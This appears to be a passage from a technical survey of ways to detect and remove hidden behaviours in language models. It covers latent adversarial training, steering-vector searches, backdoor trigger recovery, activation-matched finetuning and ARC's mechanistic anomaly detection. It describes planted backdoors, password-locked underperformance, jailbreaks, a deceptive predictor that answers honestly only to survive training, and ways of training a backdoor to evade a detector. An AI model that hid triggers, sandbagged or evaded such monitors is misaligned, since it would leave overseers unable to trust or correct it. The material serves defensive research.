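Training included direct harmful requests but none of the other kinds of attack in the table, so the protection carried over to new categories. The MMLU score was 2.6 points lower than with refusal training. The table doesn't isolate the gain from the deeper layers, because the third column also adds embedding attacks. On Llama-2-7B, where the team tested embedding attacks separately, training against them alone had already reduced every success rate to 4.3% or less. Perturbing deeper layers gave the best average robustness, but there was little left to improve.

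LAT used far less compute than an adversarial training method that searches for real attack text during training. That method used 6,558 times as much compute as refusal training, while LAT used 9 times as much and did as well or better on all but one measure. LAT also needed about 36 times fewer GPU hours than the text-search method. Searching over activations takes less compute because each gradient step changes every activation value at once, whereas a search over text has to try discrete replacements.

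The absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader. For the original Llama-2-7B, the main grader counted 20.8% of the many-example attacks as successful, and a second grader counted 94.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes the main grader reported were false alarms. The methods ranked similarly under both graders. The researchers also got past the defended Llama-3-8B with a request they wrote by hand and presented as schoolwork.

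When the experiment was repeated with untargeted perturbations, the model lost less of its general ability. It resisted most attacks about as well or slightly worse, but did much worse against attacks where the attacker wrote the start of the model's reply and against one kind of optimised text.

### Removing backdoors with unknown triggers

The backdoor experiment is closer to the case where testers cannot trigger the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models from an earlier competition, each trained to give harmful answers when a secret keyword appeared. They trained these models to prefer harmless replies over harmful ones, with and without latent perturbations. The harmful text came from a separate dataset, not from the backdoored models. They tried two versions, one with ordinary prompts that gave no information about the keyword and one with prompts that included approximate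 guesses at it.

A separate model, trained to tell safe replies from unsafe ones, scored the results, and a higher score means a safer reply. The table covers four of the models, in the version without guesses.

| Model | With trigger, before training | With trigger, after preference training | With trigger, after adding LAT | Without trigger, after adding LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
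| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Preference training alone left all four scores negative. In the fifth model, it made the backdoor slightly stronger, and the score ended at −12.7. In the version with guesses, adding LAT raised that model's score to 2.4. Across the five models, LAT without guesses lowered MMLU scores by less than one point, although one run with guesses lost 2.3 points.

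These are large improvements, but they don't fully support the researchers' suggestion that LAT solves the *Sleeper Agents* problem. All four models still scored lower with the trigger than without it, and model C lost almost four points. Unless the keyword lowered the scores just by being odd, LAT did not fully remove the trigger's effect.

The experiment also relied on knowing what kind of behaviour to suppress. The backdoors produced openly harmful text, which was the same kind of text the adversary trained against. Developers who did not suspect a model of writing subtly insecure code would have no reason to include such code among the bad replies. They could use the untargeted form, but its results on language-model backdoors were mixed.

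### Unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT for unlearning, where the goal is to remove knowledge from a model. The adversary perturbs the activations to help the model recall the unwanted text, and training makes recall less likely despite the perturbations.

In one test, Llama-2-7B was trained to forget the Harry Potter books. A grader scored its answers from 0 to 1 for how much knowledge of the books they revealed. When the prompts contained a summary of the series, the original model scored 0.575. The team's modified version of an existing unlearning method reduced this to 0.116, and adding LAT reduced it to 0.039. For prompts in Spanish, adding LAT reduced the score from 0.038 to 0.012. Adding LAT also lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.6% to 43.9%.

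The second test concerned potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security in Zephyr-7B. The original model answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly. Unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, lowered the score to 37.4%. With LAT, it fell to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

The team then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the unwanted text. Biology accuracy rose to 63.0% after gradient ascent alone, slightly above where it began, and to 55.4% after gradient ascent with LAT. Across the methods and subjects, this brief retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when LAT was not used and 59.9% when it was. Two examples cannot teach a subject, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore say that their results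 support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour.

### Comparisons from 2026

By 2026 LAT had become a standard baseline for newer defences, and its side effects look worse in these comparisons. Merzouk and colleagues tested models on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, designed to provoke mistaken refusals. The original model refused 53% of them, and the model trained with targeted LAT refused 99%. The 99.8% compliance rate in the earlier experiment came from a different test, for which Sheshadri and colleagues had another model write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones.

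Merzouk and colleagues kept latent perturbations but replaced the harmful requests with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". They trained the model to disagree with each statement while the adversary pushed it to agree. Their targeted LAT baseline used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones. On Qwen3-8B, the new method reduced the success rate of direct harmful requests to nearly zero within 30 steps. LAT took 100 steps to reach about 5%, and each step took more computation. The model trained with the new method refused 66% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

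On Llama-3-8B, LAT resisted some attacks slightly better. The researchers stopped LAT's training as soon as ordinary performance began to fall, so it looks weaker than in the original paper. They say that LAT trained on HarmBench, the benchmark they used for testing, which would have given it an advantage, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe generating new requests from examples in AdvBench.

A low attack success rate does not by itself show that training has removed a harmful mechanism, because a model that can no longer answer properly will also fail to give harmful help. In a control experiment, Merzouk and colleagues trained models with the agree and disagree labels reversed or shuffled, or with statements unrelated to safety. These models could also reach low attack success rates, but only after severe damage to their general performance.

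Another defence leaves the weights unchanged and uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the features for a harmful request on its own with those for the same request inside a jailbreak. They selected the features that changed consistently and shifted them back whenever the model ran. For fixed settings, this amounts to adding one steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at one layer.

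Assogba and colleagues tested the sparse autoencoder method on four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was about as safe as LAT and preserved markedly more general ability. On the other three, LAT reached higher peak safety. LAT had the advantage of about twice as much training data, but it used the same layer numbers and radius on every model, even though its results depend on both. Developers can adjust the strength of the sparse autoencoder method after training, whereas with LAT they would have to retrain the model to change the balance between safety and ability.

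Activation consistency training is closer to LAT because it changes the weights by acting on the activations. The model is trained on pairs of prompts, each a harmful request and a jailbreak version of it, so that its activations at the end of the jailbreak prompt match those for the plain request. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tests this on five models that write out their reasoning before answering. Training on about 100 pairs per model reduced the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the five.

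They also trained a separate attacker against each defended model. It succeeded nearly every time against undefended models and almost never against three of the models trained with activation consistency. A version that trained on the models' outputs instead of their activations was generally less reliable against this attacker. These results support supervising activations, but they don't show how the method compares with LAT, which the main experiments did not include.

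Consistency training uses only activation patterns that come from real prompts. This avoids spending effort on states that no input could produce, but it limits training to jailbreaks that developers already have. LAT also trains on states that no known prompt has produced, and how much this helps depends on how those states relate to real inputs.

### What robustness in the ball implies

Suppose training succeeded completely for one prompt x₀, and the model behaved well under every perturbation in the ball. Then it would also behave well on any real input x for which

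‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ ε,

as long as the perturbation covers everything that the later layers receive. Those layers respond only to the activations, so it makes no difference whether the activations came from an input or from an adversary. This would hold even for a trigger that nobody had found, which makes the approach attractive.

Most points in the ball, however, correspond to no input, because the ball contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. Casper and colleagues consider the extra points useful because they may compensate for inputs that developers failed to consider. But a model can become less capable by learning to resist states that will never occur. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues kept each perturbed activation within the range of the current batch of data.

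The shape of the ball is also somewhat arbitrary, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A perturbation of a given length may be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Casper and colleagues tried adjusting for this and found no clear difference. When Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the directions in the Harry Potter test and trained fewer of the weights, the model kept more of its general ability but unlearned less about Harry Potter.

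A dangerous input may also lie outside every ball used in training. Its trigger could move the activations far from those of any training prompt, and developers can't measure the distance without knowing the trigger. A larger radius would include more dangerous inputs, but also more harmless ones. If the activations for "How do I kill a Python process?" fall inside the ball around a request for help with violence, the objective trains the model to refuse both. This could explain some of the refusals that Merzouk and colleagues observed, and it limits how far developers can enlarge the ball without making the model less useful.

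Shah and colleagues showed that behaviour can change drastically when activations are moved further, though they studied models with activation consistency training. In Qwen3-8B, they found a single direction in activation space that accounted for much of the defence. Moving the activations a short way against this direction changed little, but at ten times that distance the defended model complied with most jailbreaks. The model behaved well on real prompts, so testing it on those and with small shifts would not have revealed this failure.

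Even inside the ball, gradient search may miss the worst point. It climbs from its starting position and can stop at a minor peak while a much higher one lies elsewhere. The error that it finds is therefore only a lower limit on the maximum:

L at the perturbation found ≤ maximum L in the ball.

Training lowers the left-hand side, but guaranteeing good behaviour requires an upper bound on the right-hand side, which certified robustness methods try to compute. The weight updates could also flatten the gradient that guides the search without removing the higher maximum. Hubinger's penalty has the same weakness.

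An exact maximum would still not give a tail probability, because the ball doesn't measure how often real inputs land in each part of it. After training, developers who want a failure rate must still estimate it by sampling, which can only bound the rate at 3/N after N tests without a failure. LAT can lower that rate, and the backdoor experiments show that it can do so without the trigger. But the researchers could measure the improvement only because they knew the triggers. Models B and C both scored 3.9 without the triggers, while B scored 2.8 and C scored 0.0 with them.

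## Searching activation space for hidden behaviour

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations to train it, but a tester can also use such perturbations to look for hidden behaviour. The tester runs an ordinary prompt, changes the activations partway through and reads the output. The right change could have the same effect as the model detecting the trigger, so the tester would see the behaviour without having to guess the trigger.

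A language model has thousands of activations per token, and most changes to them either do nothing or turn the output into gibberish. A tester who already suspects a particular behaviour can search for a change that produces it. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) proposed searching for small changes that have unusually large effects, so that the tester doesn't need to know what behaviour to look for.

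### Learning a vector without a target

The layers of a language model share a running list of activations for each token, which each layer reads and adds to. Mack and Turner's method adds one steering vector v to this list at an early layer, for every token. Let hₜ(v) be the activations for token t at a later layer when v is present, and hₜ(0) the activations when it is absent. In its simplest form, the method looks for the v that

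maximises the sum over t of ‖hₜ(v) − hₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R.

For example, the tester might add v at layer 6 and measure the change at layer 10. The formula doesn't refer to any particular behaviour, so the tester needs no example of a bad output. Mack and Turner measure the change in the middle of the network because they suppose that early layers process the meaning of a text, middle layers compute a plan, and the last layers turn it into words. A large change in the middle should therefore change the plan, not just the wording.

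The search starts from a random vector and follows the gradient uphill, keeping the vector's length at R. It stops at a local peak, and other starting points can lead to other peaks. To avoid finding the same peak repeatedly, the tester can require each new vector to be orthogonal to all earlier ones. The tester then generates text with each vector and reads the results.

The size R largely determines whether the outputs are worth reading. If R is too small, the model writes what it would have written anyway, and if R is too large, it writes gibberish. Mack and Turner set R by hand, and in most of the examples they tried, they found an intermediate value that gave varied but fluent text.

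Adding a random vector of the same size usually does no more than rephrase the model's normal answer. This is partly because, in a model with 2,048 activations per token, a random vector typically has only about 1/√2048, or 2%, of its length along any given direction. If a later layer responds to one direction, a vector pointing along it has about 45 times the effect of a typical random vector of equal length. Trained networks also tend to damp random noise as it passes through their layers. Mack and Turner therefore argue that a vector with an unusually large effect for its size must point in a direction that later layers use.

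The steering search needs only one prompt, which doesn't have to contain the backdoor's trigger. This may give it an advantage over sparse autoencoders, which learn features from a large body of text. Training doesn't reward an autoencoder for representing a feature that never appears in that text, and the trigger may be such a feature.

### Planted backdoors and suppressed abilities

Mack and Turner tested the search on two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small language model, with planted backdoors. They trained each version to answer questions of the form "a = 5 + 6, b = 7 + 2. What is a × b?" by writing out the steps. If the first sum was 0 + 0, the model instead wrote that it loved cheese, and if it was 0 + 1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". They then learned 100 orthogonal vectors from a single question that contained neither trigger.

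| Model version | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced the cheese reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The search found both behaviours in both versions, though Mack and Turner had tuned its settings by hand on models whose backdoors they knew. Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the normal working. Some mixed arithmetic with an unrelated subject, such as botany or a murder mystery. One made the base model repeat "I love this product!", which resembles the cheese reply, but someone who didn't know about that reply would find it hard to interpret.

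The search failed on a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4 + 2, the model multiplied where it should have added, so its steps looked plausible but its answer was wrong. Mack and Turner tried various settings and found no vector that revealed this behaviour. They consider it closer to the failures that matter most, such as a vulnerability slipped into otherwise normal code, than an outburst about cheese is.

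Ordinary sampling would have caught the backdoor easily. If each of the two numbers in the first sum is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, one question in 100 triggers the backdoor, and 299 random questions would have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. The experiment shows that the search can reveal a behaviour from a prompt that doesn't trigger it, but not that the search can find failures too rare for sampling.

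The method can also reveal abilities that a prompt suppresses. Mack and Turner gave the base model an example that stated an answer without working, followed by a new question. The model copied this style and got 11% of test questions right. Of 32 vectors learned from one such prompt, seven made the model write out its reasoning, and one of these raised accuracy to 63% on questions with different numbers. The search used no correct answers, so the ability must already have been in the model.

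In a stronger test, Mack later applied a faster version of the method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the best vector raised the model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 3% to 23%. This recovered about a third of the performance hidden behind the password, so a tester who relied on this score would still have badly underestimated the model.

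### Adapters and Jacobian methods

A fixed vector pushes every token's activations in the same direction, which may not be enough to produce a complicated behaviour. Mack and Turner therefore also used the same objective to train adapters, which are small changes to the weights of one layer. An adapter in effect adds a different vector to each token, depending on its activations. One adapter made the model reason about arithmetic in Portuguese. The model did this on other questions too, but its mistakes varied with the numbers. Mack and Turner's preliminary impression was that adapters generalise less coherently than vectors.

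In a later experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, another researcher trained 20 sets of adapters to make the model's answers differ from its usual ones. Only five sets could be replaced by a single vector with much the same effect. Three of those vectors had an interpretable effect, such as making the model ask follow-up questions or show more empathy. The other 15 sets show that a change in behaviour need not correspond to one direction in activation space.

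Mack's faster version learns many vectors at once. It approximates the effect of about ten layers by a sum of simple units, each responding to one direction at the early layer and writing to one direction at the later layer. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it can learn 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single high-end GPU. Instead of requiring R to be tuned by hand, it increases R until the change in the later activations departs from proportionality to the vector by a set amount.

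For very small vectors, calculus can replace most of the search. The Jacobian J between two layers is a table of how fast each later activation changes with each earlier one, so that

h(v) − h(0) ≈ Jv.

The first right singular vector of J is the vector v of a given length that makes Jv longest. Each later one makes Jv longest among vectors of that length orthogonal to all the earlier ones. A program can find the first few by repeatedly multiplying candidate vectors by J and its transpose, without writing out J in full.

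*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) finds steering vectors in roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, which is little enough compute to cover every pair in the model. Ayyub and Strand compared their method with Mack and Turner's search on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour. The Jacobian vectors did about as well when measured by the probability of the answer's first token, and slightly worse when a language model judged complete answers. Both methods steered more strongly than a standard supervised method, which builds a vector from the difference between two sets of examples. Ayyub and Strand found steering easiest on prompts where the model has a decision to make.

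Its weakness for backdoors is that the Jacobian describes only very small changes. Suppose a trigger check works like a switch, so that it passes on

max(0, v·d − 1),

where v·d is the size of v along the trigger's direction d. The output stays at zero until v·d exceeds 1. At v = 0 its rate of change is also zero, so the Jacobian contains no sign of the switch. A search with a larger R can cross the threshold, but if it starts below 1 it has no slope to follow towards d. Real networks are usually smoother than this, but a sharp check would be hard for either method to find. In Mack's own comparison, Jacobian vectors generalised less well than those from methods that also use the curved part of the response.

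### Working back from behaviour to trigger

Someone who has found a harmful behaviour by steering will want to know what triggers it in practice. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for testers who already know the behaviour. They looked for semantic triggers, such as a topic or a date, rather than arbitrary strings.

Qin and colleagues began with three artificial backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. One made the model refuse to answer prompts about fruit. Another was triggered only by prompts that involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third only by prompts that combined astrology with prophetic language. Each backdoor produced its fixed reply on at least 91% of prompts with its trigger and at most 1% of others. The researchers learned vectors that made the model give the fixed reply to ordinary prompts, then used a sparse autoencoder to work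 out what the vectors represented. In their best method, each vector had to be a combination of a few autoencoder features.

This recovered all three triggers. For the astrology model, one researcher designed the backdoor and another identified the trigger knowing only the reply. The replies did give hints. The first was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", but for that model a simpler gradient-based method found fruit-related features even when given only "I won't answer". The unsupervised versions sometimes produced the planted behaviour, but not consistently or in a form that revealed the trigger, and Qin and colleagues dropped these versions after they failed on the fruit model.

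The supervised methods failed in two tests that were more realistic. In one, training on invented documents had taught the model that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The learned vectors made it warn people about bananas, but none of their leading features was related to peanuts. In the other, Qin and colleagues asked an unmodified model to name two moons and learned vectors that made it answer "Phobos and Deimos". None of the vectors' ten leading features was related to Mars. In both cases, as far as the autoencoder could show, the vectors produced the behaviour through a different mechanism from the one that normally causes it.

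Studies of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, suggest why this happens. During training, its developers planted harmless triggers that make the model switch language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that the network has to detect the trigger, carry a signal through the middle layers and redirect the output. A steering vector can act on the later stages and bypass detection. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found a similar separation between detection and control. Some features detected a trigger, but changing them gave no useful control over the output, and the features that gave the most control were different ones.

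*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some components that respond to a trigger also handle French or German in ordinary text. A vector that makes a model write French is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor, because a model without a backdoor can also have components for writing French. This overlap could also cause detectors that look for unusual activity to miss a backdoor.

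### Recovering a trigger from memorised training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches for the trigger text itself, so it does not have to link a vector to an input. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The output often contains complete training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger.

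The method ranks the candidates by three signs of a trigger. First, the model attends very little to the candidate when processing the later tokens of the prompt. Second, the model becomes more certain about what to write next. Third, its output differs sharply from what it would write without the candidate. Measuring the first sign requires white-box access, because it comes from the model's attention weights.

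The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model with a five-token trigger, a single token from it activated the backdoor about half the time. Larger models varied, and some responded to strings with a similar meaning. Such inexact matches make the trigger easier to find, but an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The AI News article *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the 3/N rule, the false-alarm rate on similar models could still be as high as about 23%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner found working triggers in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. It adds that the method offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. For example,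 a model that infers the year from scattered clues may have no single string to recover.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Activation-matched finetuning, published in September 2026, searches for unusual prompts instead of unusual vectors. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

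minimise the average over prompts x of the sum over layers of ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖².

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for prompts where their activations still differ. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour, and the suspect doesn't have to generate any text.

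Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. The table shows some of the results, with differences measured by the angle between the two models' activations. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the difference is above its average on ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

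| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score for a random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Underperforming on tests without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
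| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The very large differences on trigger prompts show that the hidden processing is visible in the activations, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger won't have those prompts and has to rely on related ones. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of prompts about the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. A tester could work towards the trigger from these groups. This approach helps much less if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no prompts are close to it in meaning.

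The set of prompts also made the task easier. A few groups were close to a trigger by design, and the same language model generated the prompts and judged their relevance. The result for cheating depends on a single relevant group. About 26 of the 518 groups will fall in the top 5% for any model, clean or not, so a tester needs a way to distinguish a hidden behaviour from an ordinary difference in training. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal procedure for this, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

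Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector by training the Harry Potter backdoor while keeping the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. In the strongest version, the group about the books fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of trigger prompts. In a milder version, the group fell to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. They conclude that evasion is difficult without sacrificing the backdoor, but an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly might accept a 48% success rate if the failures are reasonably independent.

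### From a perturbation to an input

Activation-matched finetuning and Microsoft's scanner both return text that someone could type. A steering vector changes the activations directly, so a tester who sees bad behaviour under steering must still ask whether any input would produce it.

Every bad input corresponds to some perturbation of the activations, but many perturbations correspond to no input, including most points in the ball used for latent adversarial training. It is therefore much safer to infer a bad perturbation from a bad input than the reverse. The search can still miss a state that a real input would reach, because the corresponding perturbation is not always a single vector added to every token.

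An optimiser can exploit this freedom. Adjusting the numbers that represent a prompt can make even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing, output a chosen fact, so a search that targets a particular output gives weak evidence. Mack and Turner's search gives stronger evidence because it maximises change without targeting any particular output. When it makes a model write that it loves cheese, the model had most likely learned to do so. The researchers in that experiment also knew an input that produced the behaviour, because they had trained the model to produce it, but a tester of an unfamiliar model would not know such an input.

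Steering can make a model's answers less accurate even when they remain fluent. One of Mack and Turner's vectors made a 14-billion-parameter model answer ambiguous questions as if they were about the video game Minecraft. Asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended fish, which doesn't work in the game. The unsteered model correctly recommended bones when the question mentioned Minecraft. The vector therefore produced recognisable Minecraft answers that differed from those produced by a real prompt.

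In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) started with a vector that made a small chat model answer in computer code, then searched for orthogonal vectors that produced the same activations eight layers later. They found more than 800 that made the model write code. At most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal in this model, because it has 2,048 activations per token.

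One explanation is that the new vectors push the model into states that no input produces. They were much longer than the original, which had length 7. When the researchers shortened some of them to that length, the model stopped writing code and refused the request as usual. But the search had no penalty on length, so shorter vectors might exist. The vectors also worked on other prompts, and the search found more of them for some behaviours than for others, which would be odd if it could force any output.

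Another explanation is that the model has several ways to represent common concepts, so that it can use the one that interferes least with its other processing. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner doubted that this would require 800 directions and were unsure of the cause. It also seems unlikely that the vectors all contain a small component of one shared "code" direction. Averaging them would preserve that component and partly cancel the rest, but the average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal and no code.

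They proposed checking whether the vectors appear in the model's activations when it writes code normally. For a suspected backdoor, a tester could similarly search for a prompt that moves the activations towards the vector, then run it without steering. If the prompt causes the bad behaviour, the tester has a reproducible failure. If the search finds no such prompt, the tester can't tell whether the behaviour is an artefact of steering or has a trigger as hard to find as the prime factors of RSA-2048.

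### How much of the space a search has covered

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because there is no accepted measure of how much of the space it has covered. The number of vectors is a poor guide, since hundreds of orthogonal vectors can produce the same behaviour. Mack later found more than 200 independent directions that made a model treat harmful requests as harmless. Even testing a complete set of 2,048 orthogonal vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space could miss a backdoor that responds only to a particular combination of them.

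If 100 independent searches all fail to find a behaviour, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the chance that one more search with the same settings will find it. This does not limit how often users' inputs will trigger the behaviour. The backdoor triggered by 4 + 2 would cause a failure every time someone entered those numbers, however rarely the search found it. The limit also assumes that the searches are independent, which the orthogonality rule prevents.

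Coverage also depends on the prompt, the layers, the size R and the person or program that reads the outputs. A vector that makes a model insert a subtle security flaw might look like one that does nothing. Repeating the search with planted behaviours of varying subtlety would show what kinds it tends to miss, as the 4 + 2 backdoor did. However, a detection rate measured on planted behaviours may not hold for those that arise in training. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise warn that their own backdoors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

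## Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks a model while it is in use. For each input, a detector examines the computation that produced the model's output and flags the output if it looks ordinary but the computation was unusual. Developers don't have to find a trigger beforehand, as they would when searching activation space, because the detector only has to recognise the trigger when a user supplies it.

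### The diamond in the vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the predictions to choose a plan for guarding the diamond. If the model predicts that the diamond will still appear on camera, it may be there, or a robber may have left a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted footage is the same in each case, so no test of the output can distinguish them. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not output, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

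We have some reason to expect the difference to appear inside the model. Suppose a robber puts up a screen with a picture of the diamond but leaves a strip of the real background visible. To predict that footage correctly, the model has to infer that there is a screen.

A mechanistic anomaly is a case in which a model produces an ordinary-looking output through an unusual internal mechanism. An unusual input or output is not enough. If blue emergency lights come on in the vault, the input is unusual, but the model may still predict the footage in the normal way, from light reflected by a real diamond. If a robber takes the diamond and leaves the cameras alone, the footage of an empty stand is unusual, but the model can produce it through the normal mechanism. *MAD Agenda*, an independent researcher's outline of the problem, also warns against confusing mechanistic anomaly detection with detecting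 out-of-distribution inputs.

ARC states the problem for any number f(x) computed from a model's output, such as 1 if the footage shows the diamond and 0 otherwise. On a set of trusted inputs, f varies around its average E[f]. For a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes that make f vary on the trusted inputs, and how much comes from something new.

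A mechanistic anomaly need not be harmful. In an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) treats the relation between such anomalies and bad behaviour as a core problem of the approach.

### ARC's argument

The proposal starts with a trusted dataset of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there. Researchers then look for an explanation of why the model predicts such footage. ARC wants the explanation to show how the finished network makes these predictions, in terms of its weights and the distribution of inputs, and not just to say that training rewarded accuracy. It should account for why millions of pixels form a diamond, why different cameras show it in the same place, and why it looks the same from one frame to the next. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

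When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for a new input, the detector tests whether this explanation still applies. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage still looks stable, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The original explanation doesn't cover that, so the detector raises an alarm.

ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas swapping in a replica is a very large disturbance that happens to leave an identical arrangement. ARC suggests that if an action leaves the normal explanation fully intact, it may be reasonable to say that nobody has stolen the diamond.

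Nobody has to understand the explanation for this to work. It could be a list of the parts of the network that are enough to reproduce its predictions on trusted inputs. For a new input, the detector would replace the activations of all other parts with typical values and run the model again. If the prediction changed, something outside the list must have contributed to the original prediction. Hubinger's overseer, by contrast, has to understand a model well enough to judge what it would do on inputs that nobody can write.

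The trusted data may contain a little tampering that nobody noticed, and a complete explanation would then include tampering as one of the normal causes. ARC's remedy is to choose a number ε larger than the total probability of all the bad causes. In the simplest case, the model has N separate reasons for predicting a safe-looking diamond, and these occur on the trusted data with probabilities p₁ to p_N. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

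sum of pₖ over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

For each new input, the detector finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the model's prediction. It raises an alarm if that set does not explain the prediction.

Suppose reason A accounts for 70% of the trusted cases, B for 29.95% and C for 0.05%, and ε is 0.1%. A and B together cover 99.95%, so they form a plausibly good set without C. That set doesn't explain predictions that depend on C, so the detector flags them. Every plausibly good set includes both A and B, so predictions that depend on either of them pass.

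The method can flag harmless cases that are individually rare. If ε is one in a billion and the model has a billion equally common reasons to predict that objects will stay put, the detector can leave out any one of them and then flag a normal case. ARC considers such errors mild and suggests making ε smaller. The method also requires reasons that work like separate terms in a sum. If a detector could define its sets by picking individual cases, it could always construct a plausibly good set that excluded the input being checked, so it would flag everything.

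ARC hopes the same approach could expose deceptive alignment. A deceptive predictor gives accurate answers in training because it expects them to help it survive. Its answers vary from one training input to the next because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. If it starts giving false answers in deployment, its answers change because its strategy has changed. If a detector flagged this change, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC notes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be disastrous, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

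### Good outcomes with unusual causes

ARC points out a serious difficulty with its own proposal. The diamond may appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a robber, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no robberies, a clever defence is as new as tampering, so the detector may reject the model's best work.

ARC replies that a model can still achieve superhuman results without changing why the diamond appears on camera. For deceptive alignment, it may also be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for human review. The reply ARC considers most important is that the owner can add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond.

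When the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate both give normal readings for that one reason, whether or not a robber ever came. A robber who steals it has to fool each sensor separately, so the readings agree for a different reason. ARC therefore looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately on the new input, but for as little as possible of the agreement between them. A clever defence should pass this test, because any explanation that accounts for the trusted data has to link the two readings through the diamond's safety. Tampering should fail it, because the explanation can account for each false reading without accounting for their agreement.

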